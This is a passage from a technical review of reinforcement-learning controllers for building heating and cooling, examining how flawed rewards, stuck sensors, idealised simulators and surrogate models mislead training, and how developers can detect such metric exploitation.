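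Hot spots can occur in some simulators but not in others. *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) uses both kinds. The simpler one gives each hall a single air temperature, so a policy trained there never encounters a hot spot and can't learn to avoid or hide one. The other computes airflow and temperature in almost 400,000 small cells around 299 servers, with nine sensors in the cold aisle and nine in the hot aisle.

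In the airflow simulator, the safety limit allowed exhaust air to be at most 20 °C warmer than the supply air. A policy rewarded only for saving energy cut power by about 15% compared with a conventional controller, but it broke the limit too often during training. A version that corrected unsafe actions before applying them saved 14% and stayed almost entirely within the limit. Its safety check applies only at the sensor positions, and there is one cold-aisle sensor for every 33 servers, so a hot inlet between two sensors could go undetected.

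### Drifting and stuck sensors

Even new thermostats have some error. The six that Borier and colleagues tested had stated accuracies of between ±0.2 and ±0.6 °C. A sensor that drifts with age still responds to heating and cooling, so the fault is hard to notice. If it drifts until it reads 1 °C low, a cooling controller leaves the room 1 °C too warm, whether the controller is a PI loop or a learned policy.

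A stuck sensor affects learning differently. Suppose it always reads 23 °C and the comfort band runs from 21 to 25 °C. The discomfort penalty is zero whatever the controller does, so a controller that is still learning earns the most reward by switching the cooling off. A controller with a frozen policy can't learn this, though it will respond to the false reading as if it were true. Neither controller has gamed the sensor, because neither can change the reading. The one that is still learning can still exploit the metric by neglecting the room, because the room's actual temperature no longer affects the score.

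### An indoor comfort index computed from outdoor air

A developer can produce the same result by feeding a healthy sensor's reading into the wrong formula. As Ihianle and colleagues point out, most studies of learned heating and cooling assume that an indoor temperature is available. Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026), in *PIRS*, worked with a version of the CityLearn benchmark that doesn't provide one. It simulates five homes, each with an air conditioner and a battery, under one central controller. They wanted a reward based on PMV and used the outdoor temperature as the air temperature in the formula:

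reward = 0.6 × energy + 0.2 × comfort + 0.2 × grid

comfort = 1 − |PMV| / 3

The energy term rewards lower electricity use, and the grid term penalises use when electricity is expensive. For the comfort term, air speed and activity are constants and clothing changes with the season. Charging a battery or running an air conditioner doesn't change the weather, so no action can change the air temperature in this formula. The total reward of a policy π is therefore

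J(π) = energy and grid rewards under π + 0.2 × comfort rewards set by the weather and the calendar

The second part is the same for every policy that faces the same weather, so adding it can't change which policy scores best. If the controller could run the air conditioners, it could therefore let the homes become uncomfortable without penalty, though it couldn't affect comfort if it controlled only the batteries.

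Zaregarizi and Yavari disclose the substitution and defend it. They argue that outdoor temperature is the strongest single observation available at every step, because the building and its equipment link outdoor and indoor conditions. They add that they used the same substitute in all the learned controllers, so the comparison between comfort definitions is fair. They concede that it exaggerates discomfort in midsummer and midwinter, and they advise treating the result as a proxy for indoor PMV.

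The first argument explains why outdoor temperature might help to predict indoor temperature, but a reward also has to respond to the controller's actions, which don't affect outdoor temperature. The second argument makes the comparison fair, but no action can affect either of the comfort terms being compared. The five published measures are electricity cost, carbon emissions, consumption, ramping (how sharply demand changes from hour to hour) and daily peak demand, and none of them measures comfort.

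The comparisons themselves support less than the paper's summary suggests. All figures are ratios to a rule-based controller, and lower is better:

| Reward | Energy, comfort and grid weights | Cost | Ramping | Daily peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made comfort penalty | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.55 | 0.96 |
| PMV | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.15 | 1.78 | 1.06 |
| Distance from 21 °C | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.40 | 2.47 | 1.49 |
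| Energy only | 1, 0, 0 | 1.35 | 2.36 | 1.46 |

Zaregarizi and Yavari emphasise that PMV reduced ramping by up to 28% and peak demand by up to 29% compared with the two rewards at the bottom of the table. Those rewards gave the grid term half the weight or none, so the comparison can't separate the effect of PMV from that of the weights. The weights may not explain everything, since the reward with a small grid term did slightly worse than the one without any.

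Only the hand-made penalty had the same weights as PMV, and it did better than PMV on all five measures. The controller couldn't affect either comfort term, so the difference can't come from better control of comfort. It may arise because a varying bonus that the controller couldn't affect disturbed early training, which lasted less than six simulated years.

PIRS has a specification failure, not a sensor gaming problem, because no action changes the outdoor thermometer's reading. Zaregarizi and Yavari propose repeating the work with a simulator that provides indoor temperatures for each zone. A quicker check would be to run two very different policies under the same weather before training. If both receive identical comfort scores, the controller has no influence on that part of its reward.

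## Flaws in hand-built simulators and benchmarks

A simulator can supply the indoor temperatures that PIRS lacked, with no sensor error, but it calculates them from equations that simplify the equipment, the air and the weather. A policy trained on millions of simulated steps may come to rely on one of these simplifications for gains that disappear on real equipment.

### How a simulator moves a building forward

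EnergyPlus, a simulator developed by the US Department of Energy, keeps a heat balance for the air in each zone. The version in the documentation that Big Ladder Software hosts resembles the office zone's equation, with extra terms for wall surfaces and for air arriving from other zones and outdoors. EnergyPlus' *Engineering Reference* describes three steps for advancing a zone:

1. Estimate the heating or cooling that would bring the air to its setpoint.
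2. Simulate the air system, and the plant behind it if necessary, to find how much of that it can supply.
3. Calculate the zone's new temperature from the amount supplied.

Each time EnergyPlus receives a setting during training, it simulates one time step and returns the building's new state, as *Development of a Soft Actor Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2021) describes for a large office.

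BOPTEST works similarly. Each of its model buildings contains a conventional controller, and *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control Algorithms in Building Optimization Testing Framework (BOPTEST)* (2023) explains that an outside controller can overwrite that controller's signals. One type of request advances the simulated building by one control step and returns measurements, and another returns forecasts.

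### Equipment that responds at once

Under the three steps above, an air system with enough capacity brings the zone to its setpoint within one timestep. A policy could therefore let the office zone cool to the bottom of its comfort band before calling for full heat. In a real building, the coil takes time to warm up. If the zone is losing 2 °C an hour and the heat arrives ten minutes late, the zone ends up a third of a degree below the band.

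*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) notes that most simulators assume actions take effect instantly. How much this matters depends on how often the controller acts. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, the simulated valves moved instantly, while the real ones took one to two minutes. The researchers considered this delay negligible because the policy acted every half hour. Lost Wi-Fi connections were more serious because they could leave a valve in the wrong position until the next decision.

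Simulating exact control of water flow can also make a policy look better than it would in a real building. In one of the project's early designs, the policy chose only the water temperature, and EnergyPlus divided the flow among the rooms according to demand. The best policy of this kind scored −0.31 and used 8% less power than the best policy that set both the valves and the water temperature, which scored −0.32. The difference in reward is too small to mean much, but choosing by score alone would have favoured the first design. The researchers chose the second, partly because they didn't expect to have such a flow controller in a real house.

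A simulated heat pump with no minimum run time lets a policy meet a small demand for heat in very short bursts. A real unit may have to keep running after a stop command, which overheats the room, or wait before restarting. The underfloor-heating researchers tried up to twelve actions an hour in simulation, found no substantial benefit, and settled on two an hour to protect the compressor.

### Air that mixes completely

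EnergyPlus's basic heat balance gives each zone a single air temperature. Griffith and Chen consider this reasonable for typical forced-air systems, which are meant to mix the air well. They list situations where it may be inadequate, including tall spaces, natural ventilation and times when the air system is off.

A policy can cause the last of these itself. For example, it might save fan energy by heating the office zone in a short burst and then stopping the fan. The simulator spreads the heat evenly through the room, but in a real office much of the warm air may stay near the ceiling, leaving people at their desks cold.

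The simulator sbsim divides each floor into small cells. In *A Lightweight Calibrated Simulation Enabling Efficient Offline Learning for Optimal Control*, Goldfeder and Sipple (2023) approximated air circulation by randomly swapping air between cells in the same zone. They tuned the swap probability and seven physical constants to match temperatures recorded in a Californian office, and the swap probability ended at its maximum of 1.

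Some of the other constants are physically implausible. The simulated interior walls conduct heat about twice as well as copper and are less dense than air, although Goldfeder and Sipple describe the conductivities and densities as plausible for building materials. The coefficient for heat loss to outdoor air also reached its upper limit, and they suspect this compensated for the model's lack of radiation.

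After six hours, the simulated temperatures were off by an average of 0.63 °C in an early-morning test and 1.18 °C in an afternoon one. Both tests replayed settings the building had used, so they provide little evidence of how it would respond to the untried settings a learning algorithm explores. Goldfeder and Sipple themselves warn that RL agents are prone to learning false patterns from a simulator.

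### Forecasts that come true

BOPTEST's weather comes from a data file, so a forecast taken from the same file is exactly right. Zabala Urrutia, Febres and colleagues (2024), in *Weather forecast uncertainty*, set out to add realistic errors. For outdoor temperature, the error e grows from one hour of the forecast to the next as

next e = F × e + μ + random noise

Shi and Jones give settings for two levels. The low level has F = 0.92, μ = 0 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 °C. The high level has F = 0.95, μ = −0.015 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 °C. A day ahead, the error has a standard deviation of about 1.0 °C at the low level and 2.2 °C at the high level.

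With a perfect forecast, a controller can supply exactly the heat needed to keep a room at the edge of its comfort band. If the forecast is 5 °C and the outdoor temperature turns out to be 3 °C, a room at 21 °C loses 12.5% more heat than planned and drops below the band. *Quantifying the benefit of load uncertainty reduction* (2024), a study of district energy systems, describes the low operating costs obtained with perfect foresight as unachievable in practice.

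BOPTEST can also forecast when people will be present and how much heat they and their equipment will give off. *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2024) used only the weather forecasts, because the others are less commonly available in real buildings.

No published study appears to have documented a policy that exploited one of these idealisations in a simulator and then lost the gain on real equipment. The closest case is the policy that ran a heat pump at near-zero compressor commands, which nobody has tried on a real unit. The other gains described above are possible because of how the simulators are built.

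### A benchmark won by the lowest settings

A benchmark can also mislead when its test conditions are too easy. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* tested controllers in sbsim's model of a two-storey office in Mountain View, California, on a July day with outdoor temperatures of 15 to 20 °C. Each controller set the temperatures of the supply air and the hot water, which had lower limits of about 12 and 37 °C. None could switch off the fans and pumps. The researchers also ran a fixed policy that held both settings at their lower limits all day:

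| Controller | Daily cost | CO₂ (kg) | Comfort violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building's schedule | $41.27 | 22.82 | 0% |
| SAC, standard training | $37.18 | 20.42 | 0% |
| SAC, no schedule data | $35.57 | 19.76 | 0% |
| Lowest permitted settings | $35.51 | 19.55 | 0% |

Comfort never constrained any of these controllers. Even at the lowest settings, occupied zones stayed between about 21 and 24 °C with only $0.07 of gas and $35.44 of electricity. The researchers attribute this to the sun and to heat stored in the building. The sun's role is uncertain because sbsim's developers say their calibrated model did not simulate radiation directly.

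There was no discomfort to penalise, so only energy cost and carbon emissions affected the reward, and the fixed policy had the lowest of both. Standard training achieved 71% of the possible saving over the schedule, while the fixed policy, which ignored every sensor, achieved all of it. The test therefore can't distinguish skilled control from doing as little as possible. It doesn't include a cold January morning, when a skilled controller would turn up the heating and the fixed policy would leave people cold.

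The standard SAC agent did worse than the fixed policy mainly because of its starting data. SAC learns from a stored record of past steps, and the usual setup fills that record with five days of operation under the building's schedule, which heats the water to 77 °C during occupied hours. Starting with an empty record closed 96% of the gap between the agent and the fixed policy. The researchers recommend reporting the result of the lowest permitted settings alongside those of trained controllers, which would show when a test is this easy.

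This is a flaw in the benchmark, and it harmed no occupants. It is also not metric exploitation under the test used here, because the lowest settings reduced cost and emissions without any comfort violations. This conclusion covers only temperature, since sbsim's reward leaves out air quality.

The study also found a hidden discount factor. The learning program's γ was 0.99 per five-minute step, but sbsim supplied a second factor of 0.9, and the software multiplied the two:

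0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891

A common measure of the planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps. The extra factor cut the horizon from 100 steps (8.3 hours) to about nine (46 minutes). A penalty two and a half hours away then counts for 3% of an immediate one instead of 74%, so an agent gains little by warming a building before people arrive.

This problem was also hard to see in the July test, where removing the extra factor raised the cost only from $37.18 to $37.41. When the researchers also doubled the weight on comfort, the agent began to preheat, although there was no discomfort to prevent, and the cost rose to $38.49.

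### From the simulator to the building

Policies that depend heavily on simulator errors should do badly in real buildings. The few published trials show no general collapse in performance, but most are too short or too loosely controlled to rule out smaller losses.

In *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller*, Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2024) trained SAC to cool a 23-square-metre Swiss office by running chilled water through its ceiling. Their simulator was a simple thermal model fitted to two weeks of data from the office. According to the paper's summary, SAC used 29% more energy in simulation than an ideal MPC controller for similar comfort. The results section instead gives MPC's energy use as 29% below SAC's, which would mean that SAC used about 41% more.

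In the real office, SAC reduced temperature violations by 68% compared with a rule-based controller and used about the same amount of energy. The 29% figure compares SAC's energy use with that of an MPC that had a perfect model and perfect forecasts, so the two results don't show that the policy improved outside the simulator. Silvestri and colleagues acknowledge that their MPC would have done worse in the real office.

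The field comparison also has weaknesses. The rule-based controller ran for only six days in June, while SAC ran for most of July and August. Partway through the SAC run, colder supply water raised the cooling power from about 600 to 750 watts, and the researchers installed a newly trained policy. The first policy is the fairer comparison because it had the same cooling power as the rule-based controller. Relative to that controller, it reduced violations by 69% and cooling by 9%.

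Even that result depends on a crude weather correction. Silvestri and colleagues scaled each day's violations in inverse proportion to that day's outdoor temperature and sunlight, so violations on a day with half the average sunlight counted double. If the rule-based controller's six days were unusually cloudy, the correction would have exaggerated the discomfort it caused.

Mulayim and colleagues list three earlier residential trials of policies trained in simulators. Two were in Switzerland and used fitted neural networks as simulators. The five-day Swiss trial reported energy savings of 27% and the thirty-day trial reported 26 to 32%, both against measured baselines. The third, a five-day trial in Tennessee, reported cost savings of 11 to 21% against a simulated baseline, so an error in the simulator could account for part of the saving.

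The underfloor-heating policy controlled an occupied house near Madrid for less than two weeks in spring, with no other controller for comparison. The researchers had to revise the simulator and retrain the policy when two expected measurements proved unavailable, although they describe the transfer as needing no fine-tuning. They also changed the simulated humidity, because showers and open bathroom doors caused swings that the simulator had missed. Humidity was one of the main influences on the policy's decisions, so a wrong humidity pattern could have affected its settings even with accurate temperatures.

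### Training on many simulated buildings

*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers particle accelerators, attributes the gap between simulation and reality to errors in the model and to changes in the real system that a fixed simulator doesn't reflect. A common remedy for both is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters during training so that the policy can't rely on one set of values.

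Boitel and Zhang vary 25 parameters of a simulated zone, including its heat storage and solar gain, at the start of each episode. The policy can't observe these parameters directly, so it has to infer how the zone behaves from recent measurements. The reported cost includes discomfort as well as energy. In the standard zone, the policy's cost was 8.7% higher than that of a policy trained only there. In a zone with different parameters, its cost was 51.4% lower than the specialised policy's, but 46.6% higher than that of MPC with an exact model. Boitel and Zhang have not yet tested the controller in a real building.

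Randomisation removes behaviour that raises the score only under particular parameter values. Suppose starting the heating late gains 1 point in buildings with heavy walls but loses 3 points in buildings with light ones. If training uses equal numbers of each, starting late loses 1 point on average, so training discourages it.

Varying the simulator can't remove a gain that appears in every variant. If very short heat-pump bursts gain 1 point in both kinds of building because neither simulation has a minimum run time, the average gain is still 1 point. The developer has to add a minimum run time to the simulator and can then vary its length. Similarly, all of Boitel and Zhang's variants share the same basic thermal model, so varying its 25 parameters can't teach the policy about effects the model leaves out.

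Their method of choosing variants could make some flaws more influential. It favours parameter values under which the current policy scores well, so it could select more of the zones where a simulator error raises the score. A penalty on physically implausible zones and a bonus for unusual ones both make this less likely, and nothing in the results suggests that it happened.

Generating more buildings has the same limitation. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues, 2025) extends sbsim with a generator that varies floor plans and equipment layouts, and tests policies in 18 generated buildings under six weather scenarios. This variety can expose a policy that has memorised one building, but all the buildings share the same simulated physics, so the tests can't expose a policy that relies on an error in it. Contributors have since corrected one such error, the omission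 of radiative heat transfer. The developers have not yet installed a trained policy in any of the 11 real buildings that supplied the suite's data.

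## Errors in models learned from plant data

Building a simulator by hand takes a lot of engineering, so many developers fit a surrogate model to the plant's records instead. The surrogate goes wrong where the records are sparse or misleading, and a controller that searches it for high scores tends to find both kinds of error.

### Why the best prediction is often an overestimate

Suppose the office zone's controller uses a surrogate to compare 100 plans for the afternoon. Ninety resemble the way the plant has run before, so the surrogate predicts their scores well. The other ten are unusual, and its predictions for them scatter widely. In both groups, the errors average zero:

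| | Ordinary plans | Unusual plans |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plans | 90 | 10 |
| True score of each | −10 | −11 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 0.3 | 2 |
| Highest predicted score, on average | −9.3 | −7.9 |

The controller picks an unusual plan nearly nine times in ten, although every unusual plan is worse than every ordinary one. The predicted score is about −8, but the actual score is −11. Choosing the plan with the highest predicted score creates this bias even though each individual prediction is unbiased, because a plan can rank first through a chance overestimate.

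The more plans a controller compares, the more its model tends to overestimate the one with the highest prediction. Among 10 equally good plans, the highest prediction exceeds the true value by an average of 1.5 standard deviations of the error. Among 1,000, the average excess is 3.2 standard deviations. These figures assume independent errors. In practice, similar plans share some of their error, which weakens the effect.

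In *A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control*, Ding, An and colleagues (2024) trained a group of neural networks on 3.4 years of records from a simulated five-zone office. The networks' temperature predictions were off by 0.29 °C on average, but errors consistently exceeded 1 °C when a zone was above 32 °C, which was rare in the records. Even with 1,200 days of data, 2.1% of predictions were wrong by more than 2 °C. The controller compares 1,000 plans at each step. If errors were as common in those plans as in ordinary operation, about 21 plans would start with an error that large.

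Errors also build up over long predictions, because each predicted temperature becomes an input to the next prediction. *Counter-Dyna* (Ruiz de Vargas, Raisch and colleagues, 2026) warns that these errors can teach a controller wrong associations. Its surrogate model predicts only the room temperature and the reward, and takes weather and electricity prices, which the controller can't change, from the records. In BOPTEST, the controller needed five weeks of building data, compared with 6 to 12 months in earlier work. But because the surrogate predicts the reward, a controller could gain from an error in that prediction even if the predicted temperatures were right.

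Yang and colleagues restrict the search by using their learned model only to predict, before each decision, what would happen over a short period if the fan settings stayed the same. The model is a world model of a seven-zone office, meaning that it predicts how the whole indoor environment will develop. Their controller did better than MPC with the same model, which is consistent with MPC exploiting model errors, but the two controllers also differ in other ways.

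### How the old controller misleads the model

A conventional controller opens the cooling valve when a room is hot, so its records show open valves alongside hot rooms. A model fitted to these records can predict that opening the valve has no effect, or even that it warms the room. More data of the same kind doesn't correct this error.

A simplified equation for one time step shows why:

next temperature = a × temperature + g × valve + weather

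Here g is the effect of opening the valve by one percentage point. Suppose the old controller opens the valve by K points for each degree above the setpoint. Substituting that rule gives

next temperature = (a + gK) × temperature − gK × setpoint + weather

While the setpoint stays constant, the records reveal only the sum a + gK. If K is 20 and the sum is 0.85, all of these models fit equally well:

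| a | g | Effect of opening the valve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.005 | Cools the room |
| 0.85 | 0 | None |
| 0.75 | +0.005 | Warms the room |

All three models forecast the temperature equally well while the old controller sets the valve. An optimiser using the third model would shut the valve in a hot room. Setpoint changes and periods with the valve fully shut help distinguish the models, but the records may contain few of them.

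Neural networks fitted to real buildings show the same weakness. Jiang, Wang and Dong (2025), in *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common type for time series, on records from a student office in Syracuse, New York. Its predictions were off by only 0.38 °C on average, but the predicted temperature did not change when they switched the input from 4 kW of heating to 4 kW of cooling. Training on more data made its responses less physically plausible.

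In *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling* (2021), Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues found that an LSTM predicted a warmer bedroom with the cooling on than with the heating on. They point out that even years of records can't cover every case, because hardly anyone heats a building in summer.

Wang (2026), in *ThermoForce*, tested the problem directly by running pairs of simulations that differed only in their temperature setpoints. The difference between the two runs gives the true effect of the change. Wang compared a simple thermal model fitted to ordinary records, a general forecasting model that ignores the controls, and a new model, ThermoForce, which learned the effect of the controls from one to three days of deliberate changes:

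| City | Model | Forecast error (°C) | Error in the effect (°C) | Effect in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago (heating) | Ordinary records | 0.76 | 1.36 | 93% |
| Chicago (heating) | ThermoForce | 0.82 | 0.75 | 85% |
| Phoenix (cooling) | Ordinary records | 1.39 | 0.64 | 1% |
| Phoenix (cooling) | Ignores the controls | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0% |
| Phoenix (cooling) | ThermoForce | 0.75 | 0.25 | 95% |

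The model fitted to ordinary records probably predicted that cooling would have almost no effect, because its error in the effect matches that of the model that ignores the controls. Wang instead concludes from the 1% figure that it predicted cooling would warm the zone. The model also forecast poorly in Phoenix, so the Chicago result is better evidence that a model can forecast well and still be wrong about how the zone responds to the controls. In Chicago, the same model forecast best but badly misjudged the size of the effect.

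ThermoForce is constrained to predict a lower temperature when cooling increases. A version without that constraint still predicted the correct direction of change 96% of the time in Phoenix, so the deliberate changes made in training probably account for most of the improvement. The training compared runs with identical weather and occupancy, which a real building can't provide. It is more practical to collect such data by making random changes within safe limits, as *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes for Lazic and colleagues' data-centre controller.

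### The hotel surrogate

Ali and colleagues encountered several of these problems in their two hotels. For their first design, they built a surrogate for each cooling unit from the building's records. It predicted the next change from what had followed the seven most similar recorded moments. They then trained a variant of SAC on these surrogates. Some surrogates reproduced the old pattern of hot rooms with open valves, and in most of them, moving the valve had no effect on the room.

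The lookup also predicted energy use incorrectly. On 26 of the 45 units checked, predicted energy use fell as the valve opened, so a policy could have earned an apparent saving by opening the valve. In the raw records the two rose together, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.97, so the old controller's behavior doesn't explain the error. The lookup lost this relationship because its energy figure depended on the recorded history, not on the chosen action. A separate energy model, built so that predicted energy use rises with valve opening, fixed this and cut the error in six-hour energy predictions about sixfold.

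Training on the surrogates for the second hotel failed in several ways. In one run, the reward stayed flat for 600,000 steps because the surrogate didn't respond to the valve. Another run spent 11 to 51% of its steps more than 2 °C from the target, where the comfort penalty stops growing, so the algorithm had no gradient there to indicate which change would help.

In a third run, the estimate of total future reward fell to −34,000. With the hotel's discount factor (γ) of 0.98, a total that low would require a penalty of 680 at every step for ever, but the comfort penalty never exceeds 1. The network was extrapolating to actions for which it had no data. Ali and colleagues limited the estimate's influence and constrained the controller more strongly to stay near recorded actions, and a later run met the targets they had set in advance. These low scores point to training failures rather than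 metric exploitation.

The reward itself had a flaw that a controller could exploit. Leaving out the smaller charges for moving the valve and holding it open, it is

reward = 0.4 × comfort + 0.6 × energy

The comfort term is 0 within half a degree of the target temperature and falls to −1 at 2 °C from it. The energy term is −α × (energy − target) when energy use is above its target and β × (target − energy) when it is below. If β is positive, shutting the valve can add up to 0.6 × β × target to the reward, while lost comfort subtracts at most 0.4. With a large enough β, shutting the valve is the best policy however hot the room gets, so Ali and colleagues set β to zero.

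That change removes the bonus but not every incentive to shut the valve. For the main air-handling units, α is 2.5, so lowering energy use from 0.3 above the target to the target gains 0.45, more than is lost for the worst comfort score. The energy target is also low, at the fifth percentile of use while a unit is active. The formula therefore still allows exploitation, but no published result shows a policy exploiting it.

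Fixed safety rules limit what any policy can do. A command can move the valve by at most 10 percentage points per five-minute step, and the system then holds it for three steps. The 10-point limit slows a harmful command but doesn't block it, since ten moves can shut a fully open valve. The rules for giving a policy control would also allow a good deal of discomfort. A policy can take control after at least five hours if its predicted rate of comfort violations is below 40%, and it loses control automatically if the measured rate reaches 60%.

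### Learning from recorded transitions

Ali and colleagues dropped the surrogate in their second design because they had found that every successful fix pulled the policy back towards the recorded data, where it no longer needed a simulator. The new controller learns from transitions, each recording a unit's state, the command the valve received, the reward and the next state. A small computer in the hotel updates the policy every night, tests it on recorded Sundays excluded from training, and installs it if it passes.

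Two additions keep the policy from chasing errors. One ties its estimates of future reward to the totals in the records. The other, called an anchor, adds a penalty proportional to

((new command − anchor command) / 10 percentage points)²

so a departure of 50 points costs 25 times as much as one of 10. In a replay of sixty days of data without these additions, the policy drifted 49 to 90 points away from the existing controller.

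Recorded transitions can mislead a model about cause and effect, although Ali and colleagues describe them as the one source that is always right about it. Each transition shows what followed a command, but the model still has to compare different moments to learn the command's effect. If an unmeasured heat source both warmed the room and caused the old controller to open the valve, the model could wrongly attribute the warming to the valve.

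The anchor also limits how much the policy can improve. One target for the live version is a median distance of no more than 5 points from the anchor's commands, which makes large savings unlikely. The anchor is the first design's policy, which was trained on the surrogate, so staying close to it could preserve behavior learned from the surrogate's errors.

Both designs have run only in shadow mode, without moving any valves, so nobody yet knows how either would affect comfort or energy use. The nightly training data therefore contain only the existing system's commands, so training on them can't correct a model's wrong predictions about commands that system never issued.

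### Building physics into the model

Developers can also prevent a model from learning the wrong direction for the effect of heating or cooling. Di Natale and colleagues split their model into two parts. A neural network predicts how the temperature would drift without heating or cooling, and a linear part adds the effect of heating or cooling in proportion to its power and subtracts heat losses. As long as the linear part's coefficients are positive, more heating always raises the predicted temperature, even for inputs absent from the records.

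This model's average error was 0.88 °C when predicting three days ahead, against 1.48 °C for a conventional thermal model, but it was less accurate one hour ahead, at 0.31 °C against 0.19 °C. The guarantee covers heating, cooling and the temperatures outdoors and in neighboring zones, but not sunlight. *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to several zones. The extended version was 17 to 35% more accurate than other physically consistent methods but took more computation.

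A model that gets the direction of an effect right can still get its size wrong, or misjudge other sources of heat. Jiang and colleagues built a similar constraint into their network, which eliminated all responses in the wrong direction. They trained a policy on this network and tested the policy for three months in the student office. The policy reduced the heating and cooling load by 31.4% compared with a conventional controller, and average daily temperature violations fell from 1.04 to 0.07 kelvin-hours.

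At first, the policy still made errors because the model had learned from data collected before the students moved out and heat lamps replaced them. The model predicted temperatures that were too high, so the policy kept cooling a room that was already below its upper limit. After retraining on about a month of winter data, the policy made the opposite mistake and switched off the cooling on a warm March day when the room was too hot. Retraining on all the historical data solved this. *BESTOpt* (2026) has since included the same kind of network in a wider framework for modelling and controlling buildings.

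A softer approach penalizes a model during training for breaking the laws of heat transfer, which discourages wrong responses without ruling them out. *ADAPT* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applied such a penalty to a world model trained on winter data and tested on summer data, both from a simulated office. A moderate penalty cut the relative error in room temperature from 9.6% to 6.8%, but a penalty five times as heavy raised it back to 9.3%. When Jiang and colleagues added a different soft term, which rewarded their model for matching temperature fluctuations, its physical consistency usually got worse.

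### Penalising uncertainty

Another remedy is to penalize plans whose predicted outcomes are uncertain. In the example with 100 plans, subtracting 1.5 standard deviations from each prediction lowers the value for the best ordinary plan to about −9.7 and for the best unusual plan to about −10.9, so the controller usually picks an ordinary plan.

CLUE, which An and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Ding and colleagues extended, works along these lines. Its model is a Gaussian process, which gives each prediction a standard deviation σ that grows where data are scarce. The controller discards any plan whose first step is too uncertain, then picks the plan with the highest total of

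reward − λ × σ

If no plan survives, the building's ordinary controller takes over. Ding and colleagues set λ to 0.01 and weight a degree of discomfort at 0.9 during occupied hours. If σ is in degrees, a degree of uncertainty therefore counts about a ninetieth as much as a degree of discomfort, so most of the protection probably comes from discarding plans.

In simulation, CLUE had 12% fewer comfort violations than earlier controllers with learned models and used about as much energy. It needed only seven days of data from the target building because its starting assumptions came from other buildings' records. Its warnings of model errors were unreliable. For Pittsburgh in January, it flagged 68% of the errors above 1 °C. In July it caught nearly all of them, but only about 6% of its warnings were correct. False warnings make CLUE discard good plans and can return control to the old controller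 unnecessarily.

Uncertainty estimates also don't reveal when a model has wrongly learned that opening a cooling valve heats the room. The estimated uncertainty is low where records are plentiful, and a building may have years of records of its old controller opening valves in hot rooms.

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) combines pessimistic models with physical constraints for data centres, where routine operation produces records with little variety. Pessimistic models predict a poor outcome where data are thin, and the paper argues that physical constraints reduce the largest error a model can make.

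Cautious learning from logged data has also worked in real plants. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments at two sites. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), their controller trained a group of networks on logged operation to predict energy use and every quantity with a safety limit. The controller then searched for efficient setpoints within those limits and handed control back to the existing system when it found no safe action. The reported savings don't show how much the safeguards contributed to the controller's success.

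## Detecting and limiting metric exploitation

Even a controller with a perfect model can exploit a bad score, and developers can't tell from its reward that the score is at fault, so they have to check something else. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards from training environments that leave out a constraint because the two usually need different repairs, so a useful check helps developers locate the fault. If a simulated heat pump has no minimum run time, for example, they have to correct the simulation rather than raise the comfort penalty, whereas if the score ignores draughts, they have to change the score.

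### Measurements the reward doesn't use

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends logging real task metrics separately from the training reward. In the office zone, a temperature logger on a desk would reveal a cold jet aimed at the thermostat, and a carbon dioxide meter would detect the effect of slowing a fan to save energy. A seated worker breathes out about 0.005 litres of carbon dioxide a second, so with 10 litres of fresh air per person per second and 420 parts per million outdoors, the room settles at about 920 parts per million. Halving the fresh air raises that to about 1,420, even if the temperature stays the same.

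A separate instrument can still have the same fault as the control sensor, for example if a logger hangs in the same air jet as the thermostat. It also stops being independent once developers use it to choose between policies. If a team trains twenty policies and installs the one with the best desk readings, those readings become part of the score, and the team needs another measurement to check that policy.

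Energy metering should include the neighbouring rooms, and the test should last long enough that stored heat has little effect on the result. Suppose an office's walls and furniture store 5 kWh of heat per degree, and the controller lets them warm by 2 °C during a summer test. This leaves an extra 10 kWh of heat for the next controller to remove. If the office needs 40 kWh of cooling a day, 10 kWh is about 8% of the cooling needed over a three-day test but less than 1% over a thirty-day test.

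Khabbazi and colleagues suspect that stored heat inflates the savings in short field trials. In houses, average cost savings were 57% in tests shorter than a week and 22% in longer ones, although results from short tests also vary more by chance. They recommend testing for at least seven days, ideally a month, and comparing the results with measurements of the old controller. A simulated baseline is a weak substitute, because building models often have errors as large as the 10 to 20% savings the trial is meant to detect.

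Asking occupants can reveal errors that thermometers don't show. In the earlier clothing example, the computed share of dissatisfied people was 5% and the true share was 24%. One round of votes from 12 people could miss this difference, because even when the true share is 24%, there is an 18% chance that at most one of the 12 is dissatisfied. Repeating the vote on several days helps, but asking new people helps more. Complaints take less effort to collect, but neither a lack of complaints nor an untouched thermostat proves that occupants are comfortable.

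### Reference runs and recounts

Before training starts, a developer can calculate the score of an idle plant. If the idle plant outscores the existing controller in weather that calls for heating or cooling, the comfort penalty is too weak, as it was at the lowest weights in the Brussels house. *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026) supplies an "All Off" policy alongside four conventional controllers for this kind of comparison. Where a controller can't switch the plant off, the developer can score the lowest permitted settings instead, as in the sbsim test. An idle run won't reveal whether a trained policy neglects one room while heating the others well.

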